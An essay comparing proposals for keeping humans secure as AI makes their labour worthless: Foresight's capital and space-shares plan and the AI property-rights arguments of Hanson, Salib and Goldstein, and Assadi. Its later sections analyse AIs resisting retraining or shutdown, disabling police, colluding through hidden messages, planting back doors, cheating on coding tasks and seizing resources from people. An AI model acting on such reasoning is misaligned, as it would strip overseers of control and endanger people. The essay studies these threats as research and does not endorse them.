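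If they agree to trade one design for each repair, Rosa can do sixteen repairs in an eight-hour day, keep eight and trade the other eight for eight designs. The table assumes that each of them wants eight repairs and as many designs as possible.

| | Repairs | Designs without trade | Designs with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| The AI | 8 | 144 | 152 |

The gain depends on the ratios, not on the AI's overall speed. If the AI became a thousand times faster at both jobs, it would still give up two designs for each repair it did itself, so it would still gain by buying repairs from Rosa at this price.

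### When the gains are too small to live on

Rosa does two repairs an hour, which the AI could do in 12 minutes, so nobody will pay more for an hour of her work than 12 minutes of the AI's time costs. In general, if an hour of AI time costs *c* and the AI does a person's job *k* times as fast, that person's hourly wage can't exceed *c*/*k*.

When AI time costs $100 an hour, Rosa can earn up to $20 an hour, or $160 a day. Suppose she needs $60 a day to live, with $40 going to land and energy, including what it takes to grow her food, and $20 to the machine work in the things she buys. If AI time then falls to $10 an hour, she can earn at most $16 a day. The machine work now costs her only $2, but land and energy still cost $40, so she needs $42 a day. The $16 still helps her, but it isn't enough to live on.

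The result depends on how much of the cost of living comes from resources that machines can't make cheaper. If all $60 had paid for machine work, her costs would have fallen to $6 and she could live comfortably on $16. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns of the opposite case, in which AIs compete with people for land, energy and raw materials and push up their prices. Entertainment might then be almost free while necessities became unaffordable. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because serving AIs was more profitable.

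Hiring has costs beyond the wage, and Miller and Drexler noted similar costs in trade between programs. If instructing Rosa and checking her repairs costs $3 an hour, nobody will hire her for work worth $2 an hour. Some jobs may keep their value because customers want a human singer or nurse. But most of those customers would presumably be other people, who would first need income from another source.

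### Why wages could rise before they fall

Good pay early in automation wouldn't show that human work was safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model that draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, machines take over every task within a fixed time, and wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete.

If an economy has 100 workers and a basket of goods takes ten one-hour tasks, the workers make 10 baskets an hour without machines and earn a tenth of a basket each. If cheap machines take over nine of the tasks, all 100 workers can do the remaining one, and output rises to 100 baskets an hour. Each worker can then earn almost a whole basket an hour, because every basket still needs an hour of human work.

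Suppose the machines then take over half of the tenth task, but there are still only enough of them to make 100 baskets an hour. The remaining human work occupies 50 people. The other 50 offer to work for less, and wages fall for everyone even though the economy still depends on human labour. Once machines can do the whole task, no worker can charge more than a machine costs.

The model shows that a worker's pay can peak shortly before it collapses, which would give people little warning that they needed another income. The timing of the collapse depends on the model's assumptions, so the model isn't a forecast.

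### Skill or capital

The Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future* argues that even an AI that excels at everything may gain by specializing and trading with people, as long as those people contribute something to its goals. The book also proposes strengthening people instead of weakening AIs. It suggests that by the time such an AI exists, "we" might be people assisted by AI or combinations of human and AI, and that advances in biotechnology and neurotechnology might help.

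Enhancement would raise Rosa's maximum wage, but falling machine costs would keep lowering it. If she learned to work three times as fast, she could earn $48 a day and cover her $42. The next time the cost of AI time halved, her maximum would fall to $24 a day. She would have to keep improving as fast as machines got cheaper.

Peterson and colleagues were less hopeful in 2017. They expected human skills to have "little or no economic value" once AGI was widespread. They included manual skills, because manual workers today are paid largely for the thinking that guides their hands. They also wrote that people would have "little comparative advantage". That term isn't quite right, since people will almost always have a comparative advantage in something, but their argument requires only that this advantage be worth very little.

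They relied on capital instead. An economy productive enough to make human skill irrelevant would also grow extremely fast, and they cited the economist Robin Hanson's description of one that doubles in weeks. Owners of capital would then earn very high returns. Rosa's $42 a day comes to about $15,000 a year. To earn that from capital, she would need about $307,000 at a 5% return but only about $51,000 at 30%, if her living costs stayed the same. If rents rose as fast as the economy, she would have to reinvest most of the return to keep up.

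The difference matters because people must acquire capital beforehand, while they need no preparation to have a comparative advantage. Many people own almost nothing, and Peterson and colleagues warn that these people would enter the new economy with neither useful skills nor property.

### Inheritance Day

Giving those people capital usually means taking it from someone else, who will object. Peterson and colleagues therefore look for capital that nobody owns yet. Nearly all land on Earth has an owner, but as far as anyone knows, the rest of the universe doesn't. They revive a proposal from Drexler's notes to *Engines of Creation*. On a chosen "Inheritance Day", everyone alive would receive an equal share of the resources of space, as permanent property they could sell or leave to their children.

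Drexler rejected first come, first served as a rule for claiming objects in space because someone could release a self-copying machine that claimed every object as soon as one of its copies got there. Peterson and colleagues add that a race to stake claims wastes resources even if nobody claims everything.

He also rejected repeated equal division, because it would reward whichever group multiplied fastest. Suppose 99 of every 100 people belong to families that keep their numbers steady, and the other belongs to a group that doubles every 25 years. After 250 years, that group has 1,024 members for every 99 other people. Under repeated equal division, the group would hold 91% of the resources, and each person's share would be 9% of its original size. Under a single division, the 99 would keep their full shares, while members of the growing group would have about a thousandth of a share each.

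Drexler suggested 12 April 2011 as the date for the division, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight and thirty after the first space shuttle's. He thought a memorable date would help people agree. If someone found a way to multiply birth rates tenfold before then, the division would apply retroactively from the previous April. The biochemist Lewis (2009) liked the proposal but thought the date was far too early for any agreement, and none had been reached when it passed.

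Peterson and colleagues propose holding most of each person's share in trust, as rich parents do for young children, because nobody has experience owning part of an asteroid belt and some people would sell foolishly. Everyone would get a portion to use or trade immediately and the rest gradually.

They say that how to define an equal share of the universe's resources is still an unsolved problem. One person may value ice and another metal, and nobody knows what most objects in space contain. Two people can use the rule "I cut, you choose", in which one divides the resources into parts she values equally and the other picks. Methods for larger groups exist, but dividing a universe among billions of people would be far more complicated. Another model is Poland's privatization of state companies, in which competing funds managed the shares and 27 million people received vouchers. Under a similar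 scheme, each person would own part of a varied portfolio instead of a particular object.

### What the Coase theorem adds

Peterson and colleagues apply the Coase theorem to space. They expect trade to lead to efficient use no matter who owns the resources first. Suppose an asteroid is worth $200,000 to Ann and $1 million to a mining company. If Ann owns it first, the company buys it from her and mines it. The company also mines the asteroid if the company is the first owner, but then Ann receives no money.

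The theorem therefore supports clear ownership but has no bearing on whether the shares should be equal. In *Re: Land rights*, an email to a discussion list, Hal Finney (2001) concluded that by Coase's reasoning "you might as well have the Pope divide everything up". The case for equal shares has to rest on fairness, people's need for an income, or Drexler's point that an equal split is the easiest one for strangers to agree on.

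The theorem also ignores the cost of trading. If eight billion people each owned a sliver of the same asteroid, a mining company would have to find and pay all of them, and anyone could hold out for more. Funds like Poland's would reduce that cost, though their managers would gain much of the control.

### Claims that pay late and are hard to defend

Present law would make it hard for any government to grant these shares, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space. Drexler cited a treaty that declared space the "common heritage" of mankind, but that phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

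Writing a new treaty would be difficult. *Space Resources, Common Property, and the Collective Action Problem* says that countries struggle to agree even on basic principles, especially when nobody knows what the resources will be worth. Waiting until their value is clear might make things worse. According to *How to make the future better*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make its superiority permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. It would then have the most to lose from dividing those resources equally.

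Even an undisputed claim might pay out too late to support its owner. If investments return 5% a year, a certain payment of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $87,000 today. At 30% a year, it is worth about $2. The high returns that make capital attractive in the 2017 argument therefore make distant resources nearly worthless to someone who needs money now. The trust would stop Rosa from selling her share for $2, but it wouldn't give her money for this year's rent.

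Finney doubted that the owners could defend their claims. Settlers, unlike owners on Earth, are on the spot to notice and stop a trespasser. He imagined asteroids turned into fortresses and the deeds on Earth becoming "so much worthless paper". Drexler's plan already depended on active shields to prevent aggression and theft, so the difficulties of building those shields are difficulties for his plan too.

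Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) addresses the same problem by proposing that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that enforces property rights, and that every inhabited star system have an enforcer nobody can challenge. Forethought concedes that this requires perfect reliability, which isn't achievable today, and suggests that it might be wise to delay expansion. The plan would answer Finney, but an enforcer nobody can challenge is close to what the Foresight writers want to avoid.

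People born after Inheritance Day would get only what others gave them, so a child whose parents had sold their shares would depend on charity or her own work. Drexler accepted this because the alternative was endless redivision, and he expected people to provide for their descendants out of an enormous inheritance. Peterson and colleagues quote the investor Jaan Tallinn's estimate that a single galaxy would give every living person about 50 star systems.

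Population growth could eventually use up even that. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of the online book, quotes Hanson's calculation that income doubling once a century for a million years would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, while the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth in income must therefore slow, and unless something limits population, most of our descendants will live near subsistence. The chapter argues that this needn't mean suffering. If the work requires no conscious mind, nobody suffers, and if it does, happy workers are probably more productive than miserable ones. But that argument only covers minds that do useful work, and Rosa's work is no longer worth her upkeep. For people like her, the chapter suggests "pockets" of surplus, whose owners would choose not to multiply. These owners would need capital, and others would have to respect their ownership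 of it.

The chapter leaves property rights in space to future negotiation rather than requiring Inheritance Day. It argues that any arrangement must give later generations more than they could expect to gain by overthrowing it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A basic income could support people while they waited for their shares. Peterson and colleagues treat it as a separate policy that governments could combine with Inheritance Day. But a basic income lasts only while a government is willing to pay it, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that governments would stay willing.

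"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. In the US, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs some cooperation. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

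If AIs did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have much less reason to please its citizens. It might also not need soldiers who could refuse its orders. The Foresight Institute's own book, in the chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats*, warns that builders of robotic forces may not take the time to make them able to refuse orders.

None of this requires an AI to break a rule. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have, and governments tax and regulate human workers in ways that don't apply to machines. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which makes the machines more necessary. Companies then spend some of their profits persuading governments not to interfere. Every deal in this process could be voluntary, which is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on consent.

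Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. Suppose people start with 90% of all income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After 20 years they have 49% more income than before, but only 0.7% of the total. If rents have grown as fast as the economy, people can no longer afford land, and their disempowerment has become absolute.

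*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread AI use leaves people unable to afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs directly.

Broad ownership of capital is the most direct reply. If people own the companies that own the AIs, the profits still reach them, and their wishes still shape what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might prosper this way, but expect them to lose control of decisions that AIs make too quickly for humans to follow. That loss may be tolerable, since most shareholders already leave decisions to managers and still collect dividends. It is harder to say who would make AI managers pay those dividends.

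Societies also look after people for reasons other than their usefulness. Governments support pensioners whose work they don't need, partly because pensioners vote and partly because others care about them. But these governments still depend on most of their other citizens, so the example doesn't show what would happen if they depended on no citizens at all.

The process also depends on continued technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption those scenarios share. If machines never learned the last of the ten tasks, and that task kept enough people employed, wages and bargaining power could stay high.

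People could also act while institutions still need them. Kulveit and colleagues object that economic pressure would weaken the governments and cultures that people hoped to use, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. Even so, a financial claim that starts paying while people can still strike and vote is probably safer than one that starts paying after they no longer can. This is a reason to give everyone shares in ordinary companies soon rather than wait for income from space, though it would mean the redistribution that Peterson and colleagues hoped to avoid.

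## Comparison with the property-rights approach

The property-rights approach starts from the problem that owning capital would protect people only if AIs still respected human property once they no longer needed humans. Its supporters think humans are safest if they share with AIs a system of law, contract and property that the AIs themselves need. Hanson proposed the idea in 2009, and later writers have tried to explain why AIs would want to preserve such a system.

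### Retiring among robots

In his blog post "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson answered people who thought that future robots must above all have the right values. He asked readers how they would choose a country if they had to leave their own. Most would want somewhere they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not be afraid of robbery. Few would look for a weak or stupid population, or consult a survey of its moral opinions.

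While robots are about as able as people, Hanson wants them to be capable and law-abiding, because capable neighbours make better trading partners. Once robots far surpass people, he compares the choice of what kind of robots to want to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces the passage in which Hanson adds that the robots should use the same law among themselves as they use with people. People's "retirement income" would then buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

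The shared law is important because it makes a retiree abroad safer. A court that let her landlord take her savings would also put the landlord's own savings at risk. But she also has advantages that people living among robots would lack. She can go home, her own government may protest on her behalf, and the judges are human.

Compliance with laws is also easier to check than values. Anyone with a test kit can find out whether a factory discharges more waste than its permit allows, but hardly anyone can tell whether its managers weighed the harm to fish correctly. Judging the values of an AI more intelligent than its inspectors would be harder still. But the advantage of laws shrinks if the AI can hide its violations.

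### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) formally models the property-rights approach. The model covers AIs that can plan, have different goals from their owners, and have "moderate" power, meaning they are too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to be sure of winning a fight.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If the AI's goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Because police and governments would support the company, the AI also has a reason to disable them. The company therefore benefits from shutting the AI down but shares the risk with everyone else.

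Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Each can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
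| AIs ignore the humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore always better for the AIs, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. Both attack, and together they end up with 2,000 instead of the 6,000 they would have had at peace.

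Threats of punishment don't help. An AI that expects its owner to delete it whatever it does has nothing more to lose.

These payoffs assume that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would give different games, including one in which each side prefers peace if it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The choice also makes AI rights look safer, because if war is almost certain without those rights, granting them can hardly make it more likely.

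### Why a right to survive may not be enough

An obvious concession is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make them work, but would have to treat them somewhat better. In the model, this might move 1,500 from the humans to the AIs when the humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs would then get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. The humans would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

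This peace is fragile. Let *H* be what humans gain from attacking AIs that don't fight back, and let *t* be the amount that the new right transfers to the AIs. Peace requires

*t* > 1,000 and *H* − *t* > 3,000,

which is impossible unless *H* is more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which *H* is 3,999 instead of 5,000, and no transfer of any size can then keep the peace.

The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every improvement in their treatment requires the humans to give something up. Humans who expected the AIs to grow stronger might prefer to break the promise while they could still win.

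### How trade changes the game

Contracts are easier to keep because both sides gain from them. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a single sale, a buyer and a seller without a court to enforce the contract each expect the other to cheat, so no sale takes place and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court will enforce the contract, each gets a payoff of 3.

A contract in which humans and AIs promised never to attack each other wouldn't work, because the winner of a war could ignore or destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designed a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. To benefit from such a bargain, the AI would need to own what it earned and be able to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

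A successful attack gains 5,000 but ends trade. Each side gains only 3 from a sale, but if trade continues, it will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 sales, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Even then, peace isn't guaranteed. Trading is best for each side if it expects the other to trade, but attacking is best if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Let *V* be the total that a side expects from lasting trade, and *q* the probability it assigns to an attack by the other side. Using Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, trading is the better choice when

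(1 − *q*)*V* > 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*).

| Number of sales expected | Value of lasting trade | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

At 1,667 sales, the slightest suspicion could still start a war. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while people can still control AIs. At that stage humans could take everything the AIs produced, so choosing to give up a share would be a believable sign of good faith.

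Impatience is a bigger problem. Salib and Goldstein leave it out of their calculation, saying that it would generally just increase the number of sales required, but this is true only if the impatience is slight. If each sale is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. With one sale a week, that is a discount rate of about 3% a year. A small chance that trade will end after each sale has the same effect. Larger sales, or many at once, would make the condition easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein intend their numbers only as illustrations. But the argument requires AIs that are patient and expect trade to continue for a long time.

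It also requires that neither side knows when the last sale will be. If both knew, each would have a reason to attack just before it.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace, including a review that found about twice as many studies supporting this as finding the opposite. In one experiment, Israelis who were given a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies could hurt one another and would continue to need one another, which may not be true of people and much more powerful AIs.

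### What people would have left to sell

This model requires AIs to keep wanting something that people can supply. People may keep a comparative advantage in some work, but their wages could still fall below the cost of living. Salib and Goldstein add that much depends on which resource the AIs lack.

Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining its servers, but maintenance takes chip time it could use to find primes. If it is short of chips, it can hire people to do the maintenance and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, since people don't need specialized AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, human workers use up what it needs most. It would then do better to maintain the servers itself, seize the power stations and let people starve.

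War could still destroy too much to be worthwhile. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect to end with 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing the losses from war with a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Such a system would be dangerous if it went off by mistake.

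Rights would not deter an AI that could easily defeat people and needed nothing from them. In that case, Salib and Goldstein say, "We are dead either way." A weaker AI might also use its earnings to become that strong, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons. They would also require AIs to report how they use their computing power, and would deny them broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves.

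Letting AIs own property makes such rules enforceable, because an AI that breaks them can lose what it owns. Penalties would have to depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation might cause no immediate harm.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi doesn't assume that AIs will want human labour. People might do no useful work and live entirely on income from land and shares. He argues that AIs still wouldn't take their property, because stealing from one group makes everyone's property less secure.

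Assadi uses the example of Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take it, and could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that each state would wonder whether it might be next. People would also work and invest less if they thought someone might take the results.

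He supports this with the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that the grain harvest fell by 40%. However, war had already devastated Russia, so not all of the decline was due to the policy. The Bolsheviks also took property from productive peasants and manufacturers, and taking it from people who produced nothing might do much less damage.

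The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a similar objection, that AIs could agree to protect everyone who does useful work and rob only those who don't. Assadi replied that weaker AIs would eventually become as useless as people but would still want to keep their savings, so they would oppose a rule that allowed others to rob the unproductive.

Filan pointed out that this reply works only if AIs expect better ones to replace them. An AI that could keep upgrading itself might never expect to become useless. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can examine them in ways they can't examine a human brain.

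A rough calculation shows how strong the fear of being next would need to be. Suppose that humans own a share *h* of all wealth and that AIs could steal it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. The theft destroys a fraction *d* of all wealth, and each AI then has a probability *p* of losing everything in a later theft. Taking part raises an AI's expected wealth only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *h*.

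If the theft destroys nothing and people own 5% of all wealth, the AIs are deterred when their chance of being the next victims is above 5%. If people own half, that chance has to be above 50%. By this argument, people are safer the less they own. The calculation also treats a later loss as if it were immediate. An AI that expects to become obsolete only in the distant future may care little about a precedent that will hurt it then.

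### Law among AIs that don't care about people

Conspiracies are also difficult to organize, even if no one cares about the victims. Under a working system of law, a large group is committed to helping whoever is attacked, so thieves have to recruit allies who hold most of the power before everyone else finds out. If each recruit independently had a 1% chance of reporting the plan, a plot with 10 recruits would stay secret 90% of the time, but one with 500 would stay secret less than 1% of the time.

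It would protect people from AIs less if the AIs could recruit one another more safely. Copies of a single model might all make the same choice, and other AIs could recruit one another through hidden messages.

Human history doesn't clearly show how well law works without sympathy. Nobody tries to organize the robbery of left-handed people, but law may not be the reason, since most people would find the idea repugnant. The treatment of hated minorities is a better test, and the results are mixed. Laws have often given them some protection, but majorities have also used the law to rob them.

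### Rules that would leave people out

The fear of being next protects people only if AIs can't agree on a different rule that protects only themselves. Assadi considers three such rules.

A rapid takeoff could leave the property-rights approach giving rights to a single superintelligent AI, which would have nobody to bargain with and no reason to worry about precedents. Assadi puts the chance of such a takeoff at 5–10%. He reasons that AI research also needs chips and data, which couldn't grow as quickly as software improves. The figure is his own judgement, and his argument offers no protection if the takeoff happens.

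Another rule would protect only AIs that were exceptionally good at cooperating. Assadi replies that even rational agents can fail to agree, because they keep secrets or can't commit their future selves. If rival AIs built another AI to enforce a treaty, one of the rivals might hide a back door in it. He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, although Amazon is far better organized. But both are subject to a state stronger than either, so the example doesn't show that Amazon would leave the seller alone without a state.

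The researcher Katja Grace has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Assadi takes this as encouraging, because people and AIs can communicate. But people would also need something to sell, which communication doesn't give them.

The remaining rule, property for AIs only, is probably the most serious threat to Assadi's argument. It draws an obvious line between AIs and humans, so AIs could treat robbing humans as a special case that doesn't make any group of AIs the obvious next victim. Assadi doubts that they would divide the world this way if many different AIs worked alongside people in mixed organizations. He also thinks denying AIs rights would make the line clearer, and points to slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately.

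This suggests that governments should avoid separate courts or property laws for AIs. But the special duties that Salib and Goldstein want to impose would divide AIs from humans in this way. Those duties may be necessary to stop AIs from becoming too strong, so the two versions of the approach conflict.

### What colonial conquest suggests

Colonists often took land from peoples less able to defend it, but Assadi argues that they rarely took everything. The British didn't confiscate all property in India, for example, and some royal families there kept their lands until 1948.

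Assadi gives more attention to the Cherokee, who had made treaties with the US government and adopted the kind of farming it encouraged. The United States still took their land under the Andrew Jackson administration's removal policy and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. He thinks this was a mistake that hurt even the United States, because other Native American nations became less willing to trust its offers and later wars became worse.

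This reply doesn't address the more worrying part of the example. The removal damaged trust between the United States and other Native American nations, but white Americans didn't lose confidence in their own property rights. Their rule protected people like themselves but not outsiders, and it lasted. AIs could have a similar rule that excludes humans.

Assadi accepts that taking everything from the Tasmanians may have served the colonists' interests. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, and the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony. He concludes that people would be in the most danger if a powerful and separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. If AIs entered the economy gradually, they would have time to come to depend on its laws.

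### Whether anyone could own a galaxy

In a 2026 debate about whether today's investors might eventually own galaxies, sceptics argued that present wealth would probably not matter after superintelligence, because a hostile AI would keep the universe for itself and a benevolent one would presumably share it according to need or fairness.

AI companies already train their systems to follow written specifications, which include instructions such as helping users and obeying the law. Defenders of property rights suggested that if this training succeeds, more advanced AIs might preserve existing ownership simply because the law requires it. They also argued that people would have little time to design a new economic system during a rapid transition.

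The sceptics answered that current AIs sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite their instructions, and that companies wrote those instructions for chatbots. They added that whoever controlled a company might change the specification to serve their own interests. The defenders thought this would be difficult, because it would require many employees to cooperate and keep the secret.

If property survived as the defenders described, it would be because people had made AIs want to follow the law, which is a modest form of value alignment. That outcome wouldn't support the claim that AIs would respect property out of self-interest regardless of their values.

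### Where the two approaches agree

Assadi suggests that an AI that wants paperclips could get a job and buy them. The Foresight approach similarly holds that AIs may pursue almost any goal, but only through voluntary interaction. Both approaches rely on trade to give AIs a reason for peace, and neither relies on a single designed ruler to look after everyone. Both also predict that AIs will settle on respecting others' rights because each expects the others to do so.

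The writers knew of one another's work. The Foresight Institute republished Hanson's passage about retirement and called his post "one of the better takes" on how the arrival of superhuman AI should work out. Peterson and colleagues cited his description of an economy that doubles in weeks, and the online text of *Gaming the Future* discusses his calculation about the limits of growth. These references don't show that either approach grew out of the other. The 1988 papers described their market and property system 21 years before Hanson's post.

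They differ in what they rely on.

| | Agoric systems and the Foresight proposal | The property-rights approach |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection for property | Secure software, with active shields against physical attack | Courts, police and the fear of setting a precedent |
| Why AIs would comply | They can't break the rules, or are too small to gain by it | They gain more from trade, or fear being next |
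| AIs' legal position | Largely left open; in the 1988 market, the money goes to authors and machine owners | Owners who can make contracts and sue |
| Number of AIs | Many, with power deliberately divided | One player in Salib and Goldstein's model, many in Assadi's argument |
| What people would live on | Capital, perhaps including a share of space | Work for AIs (Salib and Goldstein) or existing property (Hanson and Assadi) |

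### Property in software and in law

In programming, an object is encapsulated if other objects can reach its data only by sending it messages. Miller and Drexler treated encapsulation as a form of property. A programmer can rely on data that no other program can change, just as a farmer can plan next year's crop because nobody else may plough up his field.

Legal property rights deter a thief only if the likely penalty outweighs what he could gain. If the money is in a correctly encapsulated software purse, he can't take it, no matter how much he wants it or how little he fears the penalty. Capability rules extend this protection by controlling who can send the purse a message.

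That would help with an AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does, as in Salib and Goldstein's model. Threats don't affect such an AI, but it still can't access a purse it has no reference to.

Encapsulation protects only what is inside a computer. It can't stop a robot from occupying a house or carrying away the server that holds the purse. It also enforces code as written, even when the code is wrong, as the theft from the DAO showed. Courts can return stolen property, cancel a contract obtained by fraud and decide what a vague promise meant. In a world with complicated agreements, people would probably want both encapsulation and courts.

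### How each could strengthen the other

Courts depend on computers for their records, so an AI that could alter the land registry could make itself the legal owner of someone's house. The legal writers say little about this danger, and secure foundations of the kind the Foresight writers propose would reduce it. Judges and court buildings would also need physical defences, but the active shields meant to provide them don't exist.

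The Foresight proposal to spread AI among many owners would also help Assadi's argument, which depends on AIs having separate interests. Salib and Goldstein think the first AGI might act as a single decision-maker, even if millions of copies were running. Trade might give that AI a reason to keep the peace, but there would be no other AI to punish it if it broke the peace.

Hanson's retirees need savings, and many people have none. Inheritance Day, or an earlier distribution of company shares, would give them some. But the calculation above suggests that a larger human share would also be more tempting to steal. If people owned half of everything instead of 5%, AIs would be deterred only if they were far more afraid of having their own property taken next. People and AIs could reduce the temptation by owning shares in the same companies, which would make human property harder to separate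 from AI property.

The property-rights approach also fills gaps in the Foresight proposal. A balance of power might produce a rule that protects only AIs, and the Foresight proposal gives no clear reason why the rule should include people. Assadi offers a reason, but it depends on AIs believing that a line between themselves and people wouldn't last. Salib and Goldstein explain why an AI might keep the rules even when it had some chance of breaking them successfully.

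Property-rights proposals deal with ownership more directly. In the 1988 agoric market, a program's earnings eventually reach the people who wrote it or own the machines. This makes sense for a program with no goals of its own. But an AI whose goals differ from its owner's would have little to lose by rebelling unless it could keep some of its earnings. Letting it do so would mean that the owner gives up some control and the AI gains resources that it might use against people.

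Assadi also argues that paying AIs would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, because a company would recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to repay it. But an AI that willingly handed over its wages might accumulate little property, and would then have less reason to defend the property system. An AI loyal to the company that trained it also wouldn't necessarily treat anyone else well.

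### Problems that neither approach solves

Neither approach protects people from an AI that is already strong enough to win a war with little loss to itself. Salib and Goldstein's duties and the Foresight plan to divide power are both meant to prevent such an AI from emerging, so both have to work before it does. Combining the approaches wouldn't remove the danger of collusion either, because AIs could respect one another's property rights and keep their contracts while still agreeing to take what belonged to people.

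Property rights also don't guarantee that people can afford to live, because AIs could still bid up the price of land and energy. An AI could also persuade people, without lying, to sell their shares cheaply. The software would correctly transfer the shares because their owners had approved the sale, and a court might find no fraud.
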